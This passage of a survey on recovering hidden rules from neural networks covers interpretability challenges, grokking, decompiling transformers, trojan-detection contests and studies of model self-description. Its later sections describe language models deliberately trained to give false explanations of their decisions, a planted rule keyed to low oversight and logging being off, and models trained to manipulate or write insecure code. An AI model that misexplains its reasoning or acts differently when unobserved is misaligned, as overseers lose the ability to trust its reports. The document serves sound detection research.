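Otherwise the two descriptions are largely compatible. Each of Goldstein's neurons adds a contribution from x to a contribution from y and responds when the total is high enough, as the filters do. A neuron that pushes towards 0 on the left of a row resembles a filter that rejects small values of y, and one that pushes towards 0 on the right resembles a filter that rejects large values. The label is 1 where neither filter rejects y, so the two filters combine as an AND. The first solvers described the activity just before the ReLU neurons, and Goldstein described the neurons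 themselves. Nobody has tested whether α and β correspond to his two families.

Goldstein was unsure how to compare the two explanations, and later wrote, posting as RGRGRG, that there was no great way to do it. He pointed out that if his was right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed as a check. That doesn't follow if both are partly right, and a score of 94% left room for the attention effect. He said his analysis had taken 24 focused days.

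He could also see the secret program, which the first solvers could not. He drew its three inequalities over his plots and used it to sort the rows into types before looking for patterns in the embeddings. In one check, he added a neuron's contributions from x and y along the line x + y = 133, where the program's last inequality changes, and found that the total was roughly constant. He wondered whether he was overfitting, since x + y = 134 looked even better. An examiner without the program wouldn't have known which line to try. His work is therefore evidence about the network's mechanism, but it doesn't show whether anyone could recover the program from the network.

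Goldstein's strongest check was to build a network by hand. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), a report from a weekend hackathon, he set the weights of a one-layer transformer so that it looked up each row's cutoffs and compared them with y. It reproduced all 12,769 labels. This shows that a transformer can solve the task this way, but not that Casper's trained transformer does. A linear classifier using the activations after attention could predict 85.2% of the trained network's answers, but only 75.5% of the synthetic network's. Changing how the synthetic network combined x and y raised this to 84.0%. Goldstein ended up slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

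The handmade network gets every label right without calculating any powers or square roots, because it stores the cutoffs. A reader could still work out some of the program from such a table. The cutoffs of 20.5 in row 30 and 64.5 in row 40 imply that the boundary rises as roughly the fourth power of x, which matches x² = 200√y. The remainder of x^1.5 would be far harder to guess, since it shows up only as an irregular sequence of row types.

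### Interpolation or program induction

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He argued that researchers' habit of choosing convenient examples had encouraged the belief that networks perform program induction, that is, discover compact procedures that generate their training data. If networks mostly interpolate instead, researchers should not expect to find such procedures inside them. He also saw this as a problem for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying what a model has learned, because even an excellent account of a model's mechanism might not yield useful knowledge of the subject the model was trained on.

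He also supported this view by citing how hard mechanistic interpretability had proved in practice, and neural tangent kernel theory, which shows that very wide networks can, under certain conditions, behave like kernel machines. A kernel machine predicts by combining the training labels, giving more weight to those whose inputs are more similar to the new input.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wanted to know what the model was doing, so they didn't regard the missing program as a failure. They also didn't expect the original labelling function to improve their predictions of the model's behaviour, but it matches the network on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for their two filters. Goldstein's four neurons match it on 98.7%. An account of the mechanism could predict the network much better than the program does only on the pairs the network gets wrong, and neither analysis reports a score for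 those.

One small network is also weak evidence about networks in general, especially on a task where interpolation works so well. Every row appeared in training, so the network never had to predict the pattern of an unseen row. Withholding entire rows would have been a better test, since only a network that had learned something like step 4 could label them. In a comment on his own post, Goldstein added that a network can both interpolate and use a coherent algorithm. This one might have learned the row patterns as an algorithm and interpolated only the cutoffs.

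### Modular addition

The standard counterexample comes from a very similar network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Casper reused much of Nanda's code for his challenge. The network was trained on 30% of the pairs and soon got all of them right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation called grokking.

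The trained network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. The embeddings represent a and b as angles, 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, by storing their sines and cosines.
2. The attention heads and ReLU neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five values of k, called frequencies. In this network they were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

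Suppose a = 100 and b = 50, so the sum is 150 and the remainder is 37. For c = 37, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate 37 from 45, which scores 0.998 at that frequency. The other four frequencies together add about 0.4 to the score for 45, bringing its total to 1.4.

A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing parts of the logits. The predictions got much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, while the loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

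As with the digit classifier, the network's method differs from the designer's program, which adds and takes a remainder. But here someone who had found the cosines could work out the rule, because they all peak together only when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of 113.

The contrast with Casper's task is less surprising because interpolation doesn't work for modular addition. Each row of the addition table contains every answer exactly once, so copying a label from elsewhere in the row is always wrong. A network can memorise the training pairs, but it can't fill in the others by interpolating, as Casper's network could.

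Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised for about 1,400 passes, then built the circular algorithm while test accuracy was still low, and discarded the memorised answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000. They attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks didn't grok.

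A follow-up to Nanda's work reported two circuits for modular addition. The "Clock" computes the angle of the sum immediately after attention, as in Nanda's account. The "Pizza" adds the two points on the circle and leaves the rest to later layers. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 trained networks of four designs. The two transformer designs were expected to produce different circuits, but both added the points. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

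*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

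Which frequencies a network uses depends largely on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified two-layer network that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the errors cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. An examiner who finds frequencies 14 and 35 in one network should therefore expect different ones in the next, even though both networks compute the same function.

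Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) report the result that bears most directly on Casper's argument. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, they trained kernel machines, which are not neural networks, on modular arithmetic. In each round, they fitted the training data exactly, measured which input directions most affected the output, and rescaled the inputs to emphasise those directions. Training error was zero in every round, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for the first several rounds, then rose rapidly to 100%.

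Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that the resulting machine uses the same circular algorithm as Nanda's network. The machine is built to predict by interpolating between training examples, yet it ends up following a rule that works on every pair. A network that interpolates may therefore still have a program to find, because the rule can lie in which inputs it has learned to treat as similar.

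## Other challenges with a known answer

Casper hid a labelling program and gave entrants the network's weights. Other organisers hid triggers or parts of a network. In one challenge, the organisers published the task but don't know the mechanism.

| Network | What the examiner must find | What the examiner gets | How organisers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers compiled from programs | The program | The weights | Same text or same outputs as the program |
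| A trading firm's hand-built network | What it computes | The weights and one sample input | Finding a rare input that changes the output |
| Recurrent networks for 62 simple tasks | The program | Examples, on which the method trains its own network | Code with no errors on the test cases |
| A photo classifier with hidden triggers | Objects, patches or styles that change the label | The weights | People's multiple-choice answers, and open guesses |
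| Three transformer puzzles | Missing weights, or behaviour on rare or long inputs | The weights, with limits on running the network | Agreement with a held-out test set |
| Tiny networks with a public task | The mechanism | The weights and the task | Quality of an accuracy estimate made from the weights |

### Programs compiled into weights

One way to be sure what a network computes is to write the program first and convert it into weights. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that converts programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that Tracr turns the program's rules for pairing positions into attention matrices, and its functions with finitely many inputs into lookup tables.

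For example, a program might report what fraction of the symbols so far are x. On the input "x a x b", a lookup table first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 1, 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Anyone who explains either component can check the explanation against the source code.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to reverse the compiler. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a larger transformer to write each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, its answer matched the original text 26% of the time and behaved identically 73% of the time. For example, one answer took the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative values with 0, which gives the same result because counts are never negative.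 The 73% may slightly overstate the model's ability, because many of the random programs compute the same thing. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen caution that ordinary trained networks look very different from compiled ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros with a few structured blocks, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Tracr gives each program variable its own place in the activations, but nothing in training favors this separation. Training can mix the variables in countless ways that later layers undo, as with the rotated forces in Cranmer's particle networks.

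### A network built by hand

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network whose weights its staff had designed by hand. The network output 0 for almost any text. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows a student called Alex, who saw immediately that every weight was a whole number. Training hardly ever produces such weights.

Whole numbers let him read the last two layers exactly. They compare 16 bytes with 16 reference values. For a byte v and its reference x, they compute

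ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

which is 1 when v = x and 0 for any other whole number. If v is 3 too large, for example, the sum is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. A final bias of −15 means that the output is positive only if all 16 bytes match.

The earlier layers were just as clean, but there were far too many to read this way. Alex merged redundant neurons, reducing about 2 million to 75,000, but standard solvers still couldn't find an input that worked. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and suspected a hash function, which scrambles text in a way that is hard to reverse. He ran several common hash functions on his own inputs and compared the results with the network's activations, and only MD5 matched. To find the input, he hashed pairs of English words until one gave the reference values.

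The solver worked out the last step of the program from the network's clean weights, but found the rest by recognising a familiar function and testing it. Jane Street designed the network to compute MD5, but an unintended bug makes it compute a different function for texts longer than 32 characters.

### Code from trained networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the route from a trained recurrent network to Python code. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

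1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and keep the simplest one that reaches 100% test accuracy.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state to undo the mixing, then round weights that are nearly whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and give each cluster a set of bits or integers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the resulting lookup tables.

The second step makes the code much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the code produced without this step had starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates such as "next a = −b + c + 190". With the step, the code stored the last five numbers in five variables and output their sum.

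In the third step, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 would become 1, 2, 4 and 5, since every gap is a multiple of 1.5. For a network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS then recovered ordinary column addition, in which the new carry is 1 if at least two of three bits (the two digits and the previous carry) are 1.

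MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and at least one of them solved 43. MIPS failed on tasks such as finding the most common digit, where the network stored information as continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters. Michaud and colleagues had discarded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and an examiner who receives a finished network can't carry out the first step. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often MIPS would work on somebody else's network.

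Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers trained in the usual way. They replaced each transformer's normalisation steps with linear ones, then rewrote it as a program with a variable for every path through its layers. They deleted whatever had little effect on the output and tried to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "find the same symbol" or "look one position back". The program for one network, which finds the most frequent character, shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count the characters and favour the most common one.

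The method succeeded only on networks that also coped with longer inputs than they had seen in training:

| | Networks that coped with longer inputs | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

An extraction counted as a success if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. A failure doesn't prove that the network contains no program, since the method searches only for short programs in its own language. Still, networks that generalise beyond their training range seem much more likely to contain a readable program. This pattern fits the dispute over Casper's transformer, which could do well by interpolating and never had to label an unseen row.

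### Rules with a rare exception

A trojan is a deliberate exception to a network's labelling rule that ordinary test images don't reveal. The designer trains the network to give a chosen label whenever some trigger appears. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find 12 known trojans and four secret ones in a photo classifier. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any photo "bullfrog". Others were visual styles, such as jellybeans, or ordinary objects, such as a fork, which triggered the label "cicada".

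For the known trojans, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each one. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the best earlier method had scored 49%. Yun's team set a new record. For the secret trojans, entrants simply had to name the trigger. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that ran the contest, ranked the four main entries as follows:

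| Entry | Method | Rank on known trojans | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Train an image generator to make patches that change the label | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Optimise a patch, caption it, then redraw it realistically | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | List words to which this network is more sensitive than a clean one | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Optimise a varied set of images for each label | 4 | 3 of 4 |

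The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Naming them without a list of options is closer to real rule recovery than the multiple-choice test is, and the entries ranked differently on the two tests. Nicolson's automated version also relied on a clean network for comparison, which an examiner may not have. People still found style triggers hard to identify with any method.

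The designers' own rules described the network only loosely. For example, a chair was supposed to produce the label "coho salmon", but did so only 17.6% of the time. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports a later contest to reconstruct triggers in networks that forecast time series.

Alejandro Acelas set a transformer puzzle with even rarer exceptions. The network normally copies every other number from a list of 12, but five hidden patterns make it copy different ones. For example, a pattern might be that every number is a multiple of 3. If even one number breaks the pattern, the network behaves normally. Each pattern covers about 10,000 inputs, and the five together cover less than 0.001% of all inputs. Entrants are not allowed to run large batches to find exceptions, so they must rely mostly on evidence from the network's internals. A website scores their labelling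 function on several hundred unseen examples of each pattern.

Acelas's other two puzzles also test whether an explanation is good enough to use. In one, entrants repair a palindrome detector by setting the weights of a missing attention head without gradient descent. In the other, they may run a binary-addition network on sequences of up to 9 tokens. They must then predict its answers on sequences of 24 tokens, where it performs a related but different task.

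### A public task and an unknown mechanism

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in January 2026. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network outputs the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, so the answer for 5, 9, 7 is the third position. These networks are recurrent, and each new number x changes the hidden state h to ReLU(Wh + wx). A last matrix converts the final state into a score for each position.

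The smallest case has two hidden neurons, a and b, and two inputs, so the task is to find the smaller number. ARC gives weights that solve it perfectly:

new a = ReLU(x − a + b), new b = ReLU(−x + a − b)

Both a and b start at 0, and the answer is the first position if a ends up larger and the second if b does. For the inputs 3 and 1, the state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2), so the answer is the second position. The trained network has a similar form, with 10 parameters, and makes about one mistake in 13,000.

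ARC's standard for full understanding is surprise accounting. It adds up the surprising facts that an explanation relies on and whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy once the explanation is in hand. A yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone the other way costs one bit. For the 10-parameter network, the bill is:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them;
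- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space;
- 22 bits for two further regions, where the coefficients match to within one part in 2,048, or 2¹¹.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC thinks 40 plausibly matches that number but has not measured it directly. The standard still rules out explaining a deep network by listing its regions one by one, because the list would soon need more bits than the weights.

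ARC "more-or-less" understands a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, but not a 432-parameter network with 16 hidden neurons that takes ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. In the larger network, one neuron approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how far the latest number raises that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a running maximum, which for two of them leaves out one recent number. Together, such leave-one-out maxima identify the largest number and the value of the second-largest. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others doesn't change it.

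ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections and no matching part in the handmade one. ARC therefore set the more limited challenge of estimating the trained network's accuracy from its weights, as precisely as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation.

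Readers have made some progress. One found that four neurons depend almost linearly on the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that vary with the time since the largest appeared. Another, Martin Keane, set all inputs except the two largest to zero and saw accuracy rise to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight inputs. He also worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. ARC wants an estimate of the network's accuracy, and Keane was unsure whether his analysis qualified.

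Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* use the same format on a smaller scale, with public tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. Solvers have to work out the algorithm from the weights.

### AI agents as solvers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers with known programs. An earlier project had retrained Tracr networks so that their weights resembled ordinary trained ones while each component kept its role. The agent received example inputs and outputs and a list of the components that mattered. It ran experiments on each component, then described what each one did and the overall task.

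| Model | Tasks described correctly | Component descriptions (0 to 1) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 0.25 | 62% |

Two language models judged the descriptions, and each description received the lower of the two scores. The three stronger models were better at naming the task than at explaining how the network performed it, and it may have been possible to identify some tasks from the examples alone. Their first hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and more of the failures came later, from incomplete tests or broken code.

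Known programs matter here because published explanations are an unreliable standard for checking answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with human experts' analyses of six language-model tasks. The agent appeared competitive, but the model showed signs of memorising at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 test cases.

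Agents have also helped people solve puzzles with exact answers. Jane Street's next puzzle was to restore the order of a network's 96 shuffled layers. Park (2026) calculates in *I Dropped a Neural Net* that the layers could fit together in about 10¹²² ways. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (chrismerck, 2026) describes solving the puzzle with extensive use of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, with web search switched off.

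ARC has since run a contest with the platform AIcrowd on estimating the average activations of networks from their weights. AIcrowd calls trained networks "remarkably hard", so the contest uses random ones, which have no rule to find. *Predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that running the network on well-chosen inputs beat purely mathematical estimates in the first phase. In nearly all the final write-ups, entrants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One entrant who had never opened a code editor submitted an 82-page write-up.

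## Rules planted in language models: asking, sampling and looking inside

Casper's digit classifier could only return a label, but an examiner can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the reply may contain the rule. This makes inspection tools harder to judge, because a tool that appears to reveal a rule may add nothing to what the examiner could have learned by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on language models they had trained to explain their rules truthfully, falsely or not at all.

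### One rule, two explanations

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a narrow task. It learned to answer yes or no to whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a situation involved a policy violation. Every prompt described ten fields, five with two possible values, such as new or used, and five with numbers, such as a price.

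Each model's answers followed its own randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth d used d of the ten fields and tested all of them on every path, so a depth-3 tree had seven tests and eight end points. There were 20 models for each combination of four depths, three topics and three kinds of explanation, or 720 in total. Each model trained on 100,000 examples, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 95% on new examples.

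Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with an example whose correct answer is "yes". An AI system is under low oversight with logging off. The current request has a risk estimate of 90 out of 100 and a complexity of 85, and it comes from an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22.

| | Route to "yes" |
|---|---|
| Planted rule | Oversight is low, logging is off, risk is above 70 |
| True explanation | Oversight is low, logging is off, risk is above 70 |
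| False explanation | User is unauthorised, complexity is above 80, trust score is below 50 |

The false explanation comes from a second random tree that shares no fields with the real one. Everything in it is true of this input, so an examiner can't refute it from this case alone. It would be less credible if the user were made authorised and the answer stayed the same, but Pando's examiners had to work with a fixed set of inputs.

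### A limit on what inspection can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much a tool can help an examiner who already has some labelled examples and the model's explanations. Let D be the examples, V the explanations, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always includes X. Then

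0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for somebody who already knows D, V and X. It is given in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the more likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is η, it is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Seeing the tool's output can change η, and the gain in accuracy is at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the change to the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. Averaging that divergence over all cases gives the mutual information.

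If the explanations state the whole rule, they determine the answer to any new input, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on asking the model. When the mutual information is above zero, the bound is loose, since even 0.005 nats per answer allows a gain of five percentage points.

The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real examiner who overlooks a pattern in the examples could benefit from a tool that merely points it out.

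### Ten examples and one tool

For each fine-tuned model, the researchers chose 100 inputs on which the model followed its planted rule. They gave GPT-5.1 ten of these inputs, picked at random, with the model's answers and the output of at most one tool on the same ten. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule in plain language, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 inputs. The score was agreement with the fine-tuned model. Accuracy and fidelity are the same here because that model's answers on these inputs match its planted rule.

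To ask for an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens. The main inspection tools were:

- Gradient attribution, which calculates how strongly a small change to the numbers representing each input token would affect the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", then adds up the scores for each field.
- Relevance patching, which works backwards from the same gap but uses modified rules for passing credit through the layers.
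- The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, giving the words that those activations already favour.
- Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a layer's activations down into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature comes with an automatically written description, such as "car brands and models".
- Circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how similar features influence one another on the way from the input to the answer.

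The first three result columns below give agreement on the 90 unseen inputs. The last gives an F1 score for naming the right fields, which combines the share of fields named by GPT-5.1 that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that it named. Naming two of a rule's three fields and no wrong ones scores 80%.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations | Fields (no explanations) |
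|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| The model's reply when asked | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Nothing, with a tree search replacing GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

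Asking the models worked best when they had learned to explain themselves truthfully, and it was slightly worse than not asking when they had learned to mislead. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy extend about two points either side of each estimate, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence of a real difference.

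The tree search in the last row weakens the case for inspecting the model. It generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that contradicted any of the ten examples, and took a vote among the rest. The search was restricted to trees because the rule was known to be one, but it used no information from inside the model. It still achieved nearly half of relevance patching's gain in accuracy when there were no explanations, and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. Better use of the examples might therefore provide some of that gain without inspection. The stronger evidence for relevance patching is that its rate of identifying the right fields was about ten points higher than the tree search's.

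### Why depth 4 defeats every method

From the examples alone, without explanations, accuracy fell from 94.4% at depth 1 to 83.9% at depth 2, 64.5% at depth 3 and 57.2% at depth 4. Relevance patching helped most at depths 2 and 3, where it raised accuracy by about 6.5 points. At depth 4 it reached 60.8%, and every other method scored between 56% and 60%. Guessing would score about 50%.

Ten examples are too few for a depth-4 tree. The tree has 16 end points, and if all are equally likely, ten random inputs reach only 7.6 of them on average. An examiner who already knew all 15 tests would still have seen the label for only 48% of new inputs, and guessing the rest would bring their accuracy to about 74%. Real examiners also have to work out the tests, and knowing which fields matter doesn't tell them the thresholds. At depth 4, relevance patching raised the score for naming fields from 34.0%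 to 56.7% but added less than four points of accuracy.

Zhong's team also had Claude Code try to improve the examiner. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours. The best version combined relevance patching with the model's own replies and some automatically generated candidate rules, and was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching alone. For one depth-1 car model, its rule was "yes" exactly when fuel economy was 32 miles per gallon or less, which matched 97% of the unseen answers. For a depth-3 model, its rule was "white cars with front-wheel drive", which omitted horsepower, the third field in the tree, and matched 75%.

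### Why gradients find the fields that matter

In the toy network that sorted odd and even numbers, a gradient measures how much the neuron's sum changes with each binary digit. It is 2 for the last digit, the only one the network uses, and 0 for the other three. A tool that only detects which digits are present would instead find all four.

Similarly, a model with a rule about cars may represent the brand because it is in the prompt, so a feature for "BMW" can be active whether or not the rule uses the brand. The logit lens has a related problem. In one example, it showed "yes" as a leading word halfway through the network, which indicates the model's answer but not the reason for it.

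Zhong and colleagues measured this on 80 car models, using the five fields with two possible values. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the rule used that field.

| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 19.0% |
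| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Across all ten fields, they also compared models whose rule used a given field with models whose rule didn't. The score for that field was higher in the models that used it about 90% of the time with relevance patching and 85% with gradient attribution. With sparse autoencoders the figure was about 50%, the same as chance.

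Pando suits methods that score words, because each field corresponds to particular words in the prompt. A rule about something less explicit, such as the tone of a request, could be harder to find with gradients. The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage, since they were trained on the original Gemma model and might not have had features for a rule planted later. Their results are evidence against using them without retraining, but weaker evidence about autoencoders trained on the fine-tuned model.

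### How the planting affects the result

Pando's networks are model organisms, models that researchers give a known hidden rule so that they can test detection methods. Fine-tuning can damage such a model in ways that affect the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the released Pando models and found that they scored 14% below the original Gemma on a test of chat quality. One model that had learned to output only "yes" or "no" gave no reason when asked for one.

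Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of single correct ones. General ability and chat quality recovered, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. The way Pando's models were trained may therefore partly explain its low score for the logit lens, and could also partly explain its modest score for asking models that had no training in explanation.

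In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often. Inspection tools still varied widely in how well they detected a habit, depending on the training method. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how an unintended habit would arise. Here too, sparse autoencoders gave little valid signal.

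### Models that describe what they have learned

The Pando model with the fuel-economy rule was not trained to explain its decisions, yet one of its replies was "no, because the mpg is 35". Its explanations were less reliable for cars it accepted, and for one of them it cited the price. Betley and colleagues (2025) had already studied whether fine-tuned models can describe habits that are never stated in their training data. For instance, they trained models on examples of risky choices and then asked the models about their attitude to risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Risk-seeking" as a typical answer.

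Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. Models trained to make risky choices correctly described that habit in 100% of replies, and models trained to write insecure code described theirs in 85%. For models trained on a game in which they had to manipulate somebody into saying a secret word, the figure was 66% for one word and 56% for another.

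They then removed the fine-tuning and added a steering vector, a single fixed list of numbers, to the original model's activations. This produced correct self-descriptions about as often as fine-tuning had. Vectors from the risk experiment worked only 18% to 22% of the time on questions about insecure code, so the effect was specific to the habit.

One possible explanation is that training strengthens a general idea such as "risky", which then affects both the model's choices and how it describes itself. This would not require the model to examine its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues instead that these answers depend on the model's privileged access to its own internals.

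A word like "risky" is also much less specific than a rule that someone could apply to a new case. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report numerical weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The correct choice was the option with the higher weighted total.

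Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, with weights of 90 for a walkable neighbourhood and −60 for ceiling height. A condo that scores 0.4 for walkability and 0.5 for ceiling height gets 36 − 30 = 6. One that scores 0.3 and 0.2 gets 27 − 12 = 15, so Macbeth chooses the second. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model actually applied. In separate conversations, they asked each model to report its weights.

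| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and the untuned model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untuned models' guesses show that common sense can't explain the result. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to give correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. After this training, GPT-4o's reports accounted for 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. An examiner can't provide correct reports of an unknown rule, but could plant other rules in the same model and train it to report those.

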